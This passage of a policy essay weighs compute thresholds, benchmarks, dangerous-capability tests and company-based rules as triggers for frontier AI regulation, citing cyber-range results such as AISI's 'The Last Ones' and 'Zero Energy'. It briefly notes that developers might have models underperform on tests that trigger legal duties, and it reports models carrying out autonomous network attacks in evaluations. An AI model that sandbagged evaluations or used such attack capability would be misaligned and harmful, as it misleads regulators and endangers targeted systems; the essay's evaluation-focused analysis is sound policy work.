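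Both rates are assumptions, and the true rate is hard to determine. Hyperdimensional mentions a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters. If training compute had fallen by the same factor, the equivalent model would need only 5.6 × 10^24 operations after one year. But one comparison of parameter counts does not establish a yearly rate. Heim and Koessler found only a few studies of efficiency gains, and no agreement on which measure of performance to hold constant or when to take it. The choice of measure matters because progress may be fast on mathematics and slow on general knowledge. Even the two rates in the table give answers that differ by a factor of 11 after two years, so a legislature could not sensibly write a schedule of reductions into a statute.

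Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust the threshold. Hyperdimensional argues that adjustment is futile. If regulators keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, the law covers only the largest companies while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, the law will eventually cover much of the industry.

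The dilemma arises only for some laws, and the EU's relative definition largely avoids it. The leading developers also use the more efficient methods, and the compute used in their largest runs grows about fourfold a year. If efficiency triples in a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train can be matched with 3.3 × 10^25, but the new leader will use 4 × 10^26, twelve times as much. The copy is no longer among the most advanced models, so a law aimed at those models need not cover it. A law meant to prevent a particular kind of catastrophe must still cover it, because a model that can help build a weapon is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to train. Even for such a law, Heim and Koessler say, the threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves, and perhaps more slowly, since society may also get better at defending itself.

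### Distillation and computation at the time of answering

Other objections concern ways to obtain a capable model without a large training run. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that this and related techniques can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it off the market, and sell a student that falls below it.

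The tenfold figure is probably too high for a student that fully matches its teacher, because it rests partly on how much smaller some students are, and a smaller student may also be weaker. In one set of experiments plotted by Pistillo and Villalobos, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They propose either covering every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first rule is simpler, but a developer that distills a competitor's model may not know how much compute was used to train it.

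They suggest similar corrections for other techniques. Fine-tuning would count toward the total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, roughly where they expect a detectable general improvement. For model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training, they would adjust for savings of 20% to 76%. Each correction is reasonable, but together the corrections would turn a simple count into a calculation that companies could dispute at every step.

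Inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer, is harder to account for in a test based on training compute. A model can use more of it by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or by producing many answers and selecting the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, even more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice place no obligations on inference.

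Pistillo and Villalobos would add the equivalent training compute to the total. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might normally spend about 10^11 on a request. If its developer let it spend 10^14, a thousand times as much, the law would treat it as a 10^26 model. But the same model could then move above or below the threshold when its settings changed, and the company choosing those settings might not be the one that trained it.

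The strongest reply from defenders of the test is that an answer that takes a thousand times the computation costs about a thousand times as much, so a company can't cheaply offer it to millions of users. That limits widespread use but does little about a few expensive and dangerous uses. Transformer suggests counting reinforcement learning or inference compute, or also covering models with equivalent capabilities, as versions of SB 1047 did. The last option would again rely on benchmarks. Ansari concludes that training compute is still useful for an initial screen but cannot govern what happens after training.

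### Growing coverage

A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first model above that level in its data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The projection combines trends in investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of models developers release.

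Epoch AI's forecasts range from about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030 in its conservative scenario to about 80 and 528 in its aggressive one. These figures count each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, count as one model. A law that counted every variant separately would cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 foundation models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

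Most of these would no longer be frontier models in any ordinary sense. Heim and Koessler suggest that a law could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for instance at a tenth of its compute. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models a year would fall in that range by 2030, which a regulator could plausibly examine one by one. The drawback of a relative threshold is that if one company trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and competitors whose models used 5 × 10^26 would no longer have legal duties, even though their models had not changed.

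*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It says lawmakers should be able to revise or replace the metric as well as its value. This counts against relying on compute alone, at least in a statute that provides no way to add another measure when compute stops working as a test.

### Recalibrating the threshold with benchmarks

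Benchmarks could correct the compute threshold without replacing it, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes as part of a system for halting dangerous training runs worldwide. The paper rejects capability tests as the direct trigger because they cannot reveal unknown dangers and come too late to stop a training run. It would instead use a broad set of tests to decide when the threshold needs to move.

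Suppose the threshold is 10^26, and a reference model trained with exactly that amount scores 70 on a capability index. Two years later another developer reaches 70 with 4 × 10^25 operations. The regulator concludes that this capability now takes 40% of the former compute and lowers the threshold to 4 × 10^25. In general, if the reference model used $C_{\text{ref}}$ and the new model $C_{\text{new}}$, then

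$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{old}} \times \frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. With a margin of two, the new threshold would be 2 × 10^25. They leave open which tests to use.

The hybrid resembles "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its methods. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against that metric in 2024 because each developer would have to measure it after training and outsiders would struggle to check the result. The hybrid avoids much of this problem because the regulator measures efficiency occasionally, for the whole industry, and each developer still compares its planned number of operations with a published threshold.

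Like a pure compute test, the hybrid gives early notice and relies on a simple count, but it ignores differences between developers. The most efficient developer sets the threshold for everyone, so a less skilled company could cross it with a much weaker model. The hybrid also doesn't count extra inference compute. A regulator might test the new model with long reasoning and lower the threshold, but the new threshold would still apply only to training compute.

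Benchmarks introduce their own errors. A contaminated model seems to need less compute to reach the reference score than it really does, and the resulting cut in the compute threshold would affect the whole industry. A distilled model could also lower the threshold, although other developers can't reproduce its efficiency without a comparable teacher. Once the tests saturate, the regulator can no longer use them to tell which model matches the reference. The regulator also needs reliable compute figures for efficient models below the threshold, whose developers may have no duty to report them.

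The choice of reference model matters even more than these errors. If the reference stays fixed and efficiency improves threefold a year, the threshold falls from 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. If the regulator always uses the newest leading model, and the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, the threshold rises to 1.6 × 10^27 over the same period. The two results differ by a factor of 144 because the first rule tracks a fixed level of capability while the second tracks the frontier.

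## The case for testing dangerous capabilities, or regulating by company

Training compute and general benchmarks both measure how advanced a model is. A law meant to prevent cyberattacks or epidemics could instead use dangerous-capability evaluations, which test more directly whether a model can help cause such harms. Another option is to regulate the largest AI companies, whatever their models can do.

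### How a capability threshold works

Developers already use dangerous-capability evaluations in their own safety policies. A developer describes an ability that would make severe harm more likely. It then chooses tests that a model with this ability should pass, runs them with the model's safeguards switched off, and judges from the results whether the model has the ability. If it does, the policy calls for stronger protections.

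The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets without human help, given only a broad goal. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

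Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers significant help to people with basic technical training in producing known types of weapon. CB-2 covers help to groups with more expertise in producing novel weapons that could do far more damage.

Because none of these thresholds is a score, someone has to decide what counts as "significant" help or a "hardened" target, and experts who accept every test result could still disagree. Such disagreement is tolerable in a company's internal policy, but in a statute it would leave a developer unsure whether the law covered its model until a regulator or court had interpreted the evidence.

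### What general benchmarks leave out

The main argument for testing separately for dangers is that popular general benchmarks barely cover them. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU's Code of Practice, which turns the AI Act's duties for the most capable models into specific commitments. The code lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities (ways a model tends to behave) that matter for systemic risk.

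The questions came from six benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, a test for social bias, and the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam. Human experts labeled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. Three language models then labeled the same sample, and the researchers used the one that agreed most closely with the experts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set.

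| Capability or propensity | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
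| Automated AI research | 0 |

A separate breakdown in the paper gives 106,680 questions for hallucination, but the difference is too small to affect the pattern. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the code's four systemic risks, although the code itself does not link its categories to particular risks. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2% of questions, mainly because the researchers counted hallucination and bias toward it. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks accounted for 1.7%, cyber offence for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%.

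Using a model as the judge adds uncertainty. The judge agreed well with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But these averages are almost no evidence of how well it handled the rare categories. If only 31 of the 194,955 questions concern cyberattacks, a random sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 of them on average, so the experts had almost no chance to check whether the judge recognized them. Prandi and colleagues say their zero counts would hold even with a significant margin of error, which is plausible, but their sample could not test it. The broad finding is safer, because the judge would have to have missed about 1,900 cyber questions for their share to reach even 1%.

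The judge also applied some labels too broadly. It labeled 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination, largely because a wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination.

The study is less relevant to the proposal of Hobbhahn and colleagues than it might seem. None of the six benchmarks is in their suggested basket, although MMLU is a close relative of MMLU-Pro, and Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out coding and mathematics tests. More importantly, a test can predict an ability that it has no questions about. Prandi and colleagues cite research finding that general capability often explains high scores on safety benchmarks. Their results are strong evidence that general benchmarks can't replace a risk assessment, but they don't show that these benchmarks are bad at identifying the models that need one.

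### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built "The Last Ones" to measure one dangerous capability, attacking a corporate network without human help. The model starts with access to a simulated network of about 20 machines and tries to take full control of it in a 32-step attack. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the same work would take a person 20 hours.

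Testers measure how far each run gets, so even an unfinished run gives a useful result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected more computation to improve the results further.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and reported the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The July results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify once the developer releases them.

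| Model | Results published | Completed runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten runs are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% interval for a model's success rate is about 7% to 65% if it succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, and 26% to 88% if it succeeds in 6. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore have the same success rate on this test. AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence that the newer version is stronger. The first version never completed it, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If a regulator had classified Mythos Preview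 on the April results, it might have needed to test the model again a month later.

The passing mark also matters. If a law covered any model that completed the attack at least once in ten runs, a model with a 10% chance of success on each run would qualify about 65% of the time. Its legal status would depend heavily on luck. Such a law would cover Kimi K3, although UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the leading models. The strongest US models reached 28.5 steps on average. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, they achieved the most serious level of control on an average of 20, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

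The Last Ones is also easier than a real attack on a well-defended company, because its network has no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

By July, four closed-weight models had completed the attack, so AISI needed a harder test. Its next major test, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6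 Sol had never solved it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while an infrastructure problem cut another short. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error had given both models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. That makes the result less impressive, though the models still had no login credentials. OpenAI rates both models as Critical for cybersecurity. Their behavior supports this rating, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, because they formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools.

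Dangerous-capability evaluations can saturate just as general benchmarks do. Zero Energy went from never being solved to being solved on every attempt, with no stage in between, so its success rate can't be used to tell which Astra model is stronger. The two models do differ in cost, with a median of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A law that relied on such tests would need a steady supply of new ones.

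### From a test score to actual harm

A model that passes a test of dangerous capabilities will not necessarily be able to cause harm. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or could evade a capable security team. Real attackers would also have to get past the safeguards that AISI had switched off. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

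The gap is harder to judge for biological weapons, because the usual worry is that a model will help a person who must still do the laboratory work. A model might answer every question correctly and still be of little use to someone who can't keep cells alive. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

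The trial found no benefit, but it could easily have missed one. Only 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI, and 5 of 76 without it. With so few successes, the 95% interval for AI's effect runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. In relative terms, AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or nearly tripled it.

The models also dated from mid-2025, so they were several generations old by December 2026. Because the participants were novices, the trial is more relevant to a threshold like CB-1 than to one like CB-2. The trial gives a regulator good reason not to treat a high score on biology questions as proof that a model makes novices dangerous, but it doesn't show that current models are harmless. A larger trial could narrow the interval, but developers would probably still have replaced the tested models by the time the results arrived.

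### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a technology-policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, reject dangerous capabilities as a legal trigger for another reason. If discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has an incentive not to look for it. They think much of the value of regulation lies in helping the public and government understand these risks before they become obvious. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that some dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

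They would regulate the developer instead. Their sample wording would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a law could instead count only spending on computation.

One advantage is that the list of companies that can spend such sums changes more slowly than the list of leading models or the methods used to build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below the usual compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A law aimed at large developers would have covered it without any test of the model.

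Ball and Ramakrishnan also think regulating AI is more like regulating banks than regulating drugs. US law regulates drugs largely product by product, because a drug changes little once it is on the market. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. Similarly, an AI developer could let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and neither failure is a property of a model. Two models that are fairly safe separately might also be dangerous together, for instance if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other knows more about biological threats.

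Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a law that requires a report for each new model invites arguments over whether the latest update qualifies. The developer could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, and make extra reports before decisions that would substantially increase capability or risk.

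The spending threshold is also hard to define. Under the sample wording, research counts only if its express or foreseeable aim is a model with broad abilities comparable to or better than a typical human's. A large technology company could dispute which of its engineers and chips are used for such research. It could also divide the spending among subsidiaries, although Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. These disputes mostly concern ordinary accounts, so a regulator could probably settle them more easily than disputes over synthetic data or failed training runs.

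Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed design, in which training one model above a compute threshold brings the whole company under the law. The American state laws work partly in this way, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies above a revenue floor. A benchmark score could be used in place of the compute threshold. If a company released a model that matched the reference score, its duties could cover its security, staff vetting and other models as well as that model.

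### A capable model from a small company

A law that regulates only large companies may miss a small one that builds a dangerous model. Smaller companies can copy methods that the leaders paid to discover, and distillation reduces their costs further. A company might spend $200 million a year, release a model capable of serious cyberattacks, and have no duties under a law that covers only companies spending at least $1 billion a year.

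The leaders' advantage in cyber capability is short-lived. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In July 2026, about three months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts. That result gives a regulator reason to look at the model whether or not its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, spends $1 billion a year.

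Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the copies or monitor how people use them. A rule that applies to a company only after it has grown large would come too late for a model whose weights it released while it was small.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to how the law should then deal with the remaining models. They suggest a separate regime if the number of firms is manageable, and heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They also argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the most advanced models bring risks of their own. That is a good argument for regulating large developers, but it gives regulators no way to find a dangerous model built by anyone else.

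### What general scores can still do

Supporters of general benchmarks can reply that a regulator needs a cheap way to decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a limit of $1,000 per benchmark, which would keep the cost of this screening low.

Running a danger test can be nearly as cheap. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks costs roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, or about $850 for ten runs. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. But AISI needed five months to build that test, and testers need a version of the model without its normal safeguards. Other dangers require other tests, and a laboratory trial with human volunteers is far more demanding. The cost argument for a general screen is therefore sound, but the savings come from avoiding the work of preparing danger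 tests and getting access to models, rather than from cheaper computation.

General scores may also give some warning of harmful uses that nobody has thought to test. A model that gets much better at reasoning, programming and long tasks will probably get better at many harmful activities that rely on the same skills. The Astra models' use of hypotheses and homemade tools in Zero Energy fits this view, since both are general problem-solving skills. Similar rates of progress on cyber and general software tasks also fit it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For general software tasks, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months using data from METR, a research nonprofit.

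Two rising trends are weak evidence about any single model, however, because models released in the same month could differ considerably in cyber skill. A general screen could also miss a specialized biology model, so the law would still need a way to add such models individually, as the EU Act allows for general-purpose models.

Developers' incentives are another reason to use general scores as the trigger for legal duties. A developer may be tempted to underperform on a test that triggers those duties, but it also wants to advertise that its model is the best at coding or mathematics. Few developers would want to advertise a model's ability to help people make biological weapons. A regulator can therefore expect more honest effort on the general tests and reserve its own testing staff for dangerous capabilities, which developers have little reason to reveal.

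## Can reasoning benchmarks tell frontier models apart?

A general score can trigger legal duties only if its test separates the leading models from the rest and keeps doing so long enough to be useful to a regulator. Reasoning tests have had particular trouble meeting the second condition. The seven most relevant here are three short-answer exams, one set of research-level mathematics problems, and three generations of abstract puzzles.

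### Exams with short answers

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, the older general-knowledge test. It has more than 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, according to the summary in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026). Each question has ten options instead of MMLU's four, so a model that guesses scores about 10% instead of 25%. MMLU-Pro also drops easy factual questions and adds problems that take several steps to solve. These changes made differences between models easier to see. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 1 percentage point on MMLU and by 9 on MMLU-Pro.

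GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions from GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would be little help. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human results for the full set. People who held or were working toward a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognized as flawed. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, with free use of the web and more than half an hour spent on the average question. A question entered the Diamond subset only if both experts who checked it had answered correctly and most of the non-experts had not. Those experts' accuracy on Diamond is 100% because of this selection rule, and the 65% is for the full set, so neither figure is a human baseline for Diamond.

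Anyone can download both tests with their answers, so neither has any protection against contamination.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in January 2025, has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a mix of multiple-choice questions and short-answer questions graded by exact match, some with an image. The organizers tested every proposed question on leading AI models and rejected those the models answered correctly. Of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, the models failed to answer about 13,000, which expert reviewers cut to 2,500, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, though the filtering more or less guaranteed a low score. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science.

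The exam's questions are public, but the organizers also keep a private set. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, they occasionally use it to measure overfitting to the public questions.

### Research mathematics

FrontierMath relies on keeping its problems secret. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 problems, mostly by mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each writer spent some weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one problem that a computer could check, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has published only two of the Tier 4 problems. It estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest ones take several days, but there is no human score to compare with a model's.

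One of the problem writers recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that every answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, so that models could not realistically guess it. The rule in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* is a little looser. The model submits a short Python program that returns the answer, which is often but not always a whole number. While working, the model can run other programs and use up to one million tokens. A correct answer scores one point, and a wrong or missing answer scores zero.

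OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. This caused a dispute over the original problem set when people learned that OpenAI held nearly all the problems and solutions, and that Epoch AI had kept back only 50 for independent testing. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), the two organizations replied that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a regulator still could not use a test that only one of the companies it regulates can read.

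### Puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests come from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 gives the model a few pairs of colored grids. The model must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no specialist knowledge, and people usually find them manageable.

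ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles hidden. In the 2025 competition described in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), each entry ran without an internet connection on 240 unseen puzzles, and the grand prize required a score of at least 85% on the more closely guarded half. Testing a commercial model requires sending the puzzles to its developer's servers, so ARC Prize uses a separate "semi-private" set for these models.

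ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Before the launch, ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles, and people solved every one. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring. If a level takes the human baseline $h$ actions and the model $a$ actions, the model's score for that level is

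$$s = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

At launch, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finishes a level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

The score therefore differs from the share of games solved. Ignoring the extra weight on later levels, a model could reach 62.7% by finishing about 63% of the levels as efficiently as the baseline player and failing the rest, or by finishing all of them with 26% more actions. A statute that set a threshold in these units would have to explain them at length. The test is also expensive. One run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, far above Hobbhahn and colleagues' limit of $1,000.

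### How long each test lasted

Most of the tests have gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved. The early score for ARC-AGI-1 comes from *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), and the later one comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The launch figure for ARC-AGI-3 comes from the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Two of the latest scores come from OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

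| Test | Early score | Latest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | – | Hobbhahn and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (GPT-4, at release) | – | *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% (January 2025) | 65.0%, with tools (September 2026) | Live Science; OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, corrected set (September 2026) | Sina |
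| ARC-AGI-1 | 33% (2024) | 97.5% (July 2026) | *ARC Prize 2024*; The Decoder |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) | *ARC-AGI-2*; OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7%, Standard harness (September 2026) | *ARC-AGI-3*; ARC Prize |

The two dashes mark tests that at least one major evaluator has abandoned. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes a general index of model performance, had dropped MMLU-Pro from the index by September 3, 2026, but still included GPQA Diamond and HLE, according to its page *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. By late October, the company classed all three as "legacy" in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and used a version called HLE-Diamond instead.

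The pairs of scores are only roughly comparable. For instance, the 33% on ARC-AGI-1 came from a competition program rather than a commercial model, and the 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 is OpenAI's own figure.

If a test has plenty of room until the best score reaches 80%, ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, since the best entry in the 2024 competition scored only 55.5%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted 16 months at most, from March 2025 to July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%. FrontierMath's Tier 4 lasted 11 months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the model reached 88% in June 2026. ARC-AGI-3 still has room on ARC Prize's Standard harness, but GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% within six months of the test's launch on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. HLE is the exception among the newer tests, because the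 best score in OpenAI's table was still 65.0% after 20 months.

For part of that time, a new test may be too hard to tell models apart. The Decoder's launch report on ARC-AGI-3 gave four leading models scores between 0.00% and 0.37%, too low to rank them. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. A regulator reviewing the test in March and September 2026, on Hobbhahn and colleagues' six-month schedule, would have found it too hard in March and, on one of the two harnesses, too easy in September.

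Tier 4's successor can't reliably tell frontier models apart yet either. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* asked models to prove or disprove 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, using Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while four other models solved none. A difference of two problems in 68 could easily be luck.

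### A saturation rule that misses saturation

Hobbhahn and colleagues would treat a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of the ceiling. None of the latest scores in the table is that close to 100%, so this rule would not exclude any test that has a latest score listed.

Tier 4 falls short most clearly. Epoch AI declared it saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. According to Sina, the leading scores were 97.6% for Astra, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lowering the ceiling to 98% to allow for faulty problems would put only Astra within a point of it.

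The rule also works badly on small tests. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems left, so each is worth 2.4 points, and a model can get within one point of the ceiling only by solving all of them. Astra's 97.6%, for example, is 40 out of 41. Three models would need perfect scores before the test could be retired under the rule.

Epoch AI's verdict, however, is based on whether each problem has been solved by some model in some run, while a regulator applying the rule cares more about whether the scores still differ. On Tier 4 they do, but only slightly. Astra solved about three more problems than Fable 5, which solved about three more than Sol. The standard error of Sol's score is nearly six points, so the order of Fable 5 and Sol may be due to chance.

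A better rule would be to retire a test when the differences between models near the threshold are no larger than the measurement error. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) proposes a saturation index that takes uncertainty into account. Scale AI already does something similar in its HLE rankings, where one model ranks above another only if their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* also questions the common belief that private test sets protect a benchmark from saturation, and the histories of Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 are consistent with that doubt. Keeping a test private helps prevent leaked answers, but models can still saturate it as they improve.

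A saturated test may still have some use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared the written working behind models' correct answers. When an evaluator judged these transcripts in pairs, the results predicted performance on harder questions with 5.3 times less error than the saturated scores alone. But the study's methods sometimes failed on new kinds of model, and underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. This is a serious weakness, because a regulator would need the methods most when a new kind of model appears. Transcripts could support a decision to investigate a model, but they would make a poor legal threshold.

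### Wrong answers in the answer key

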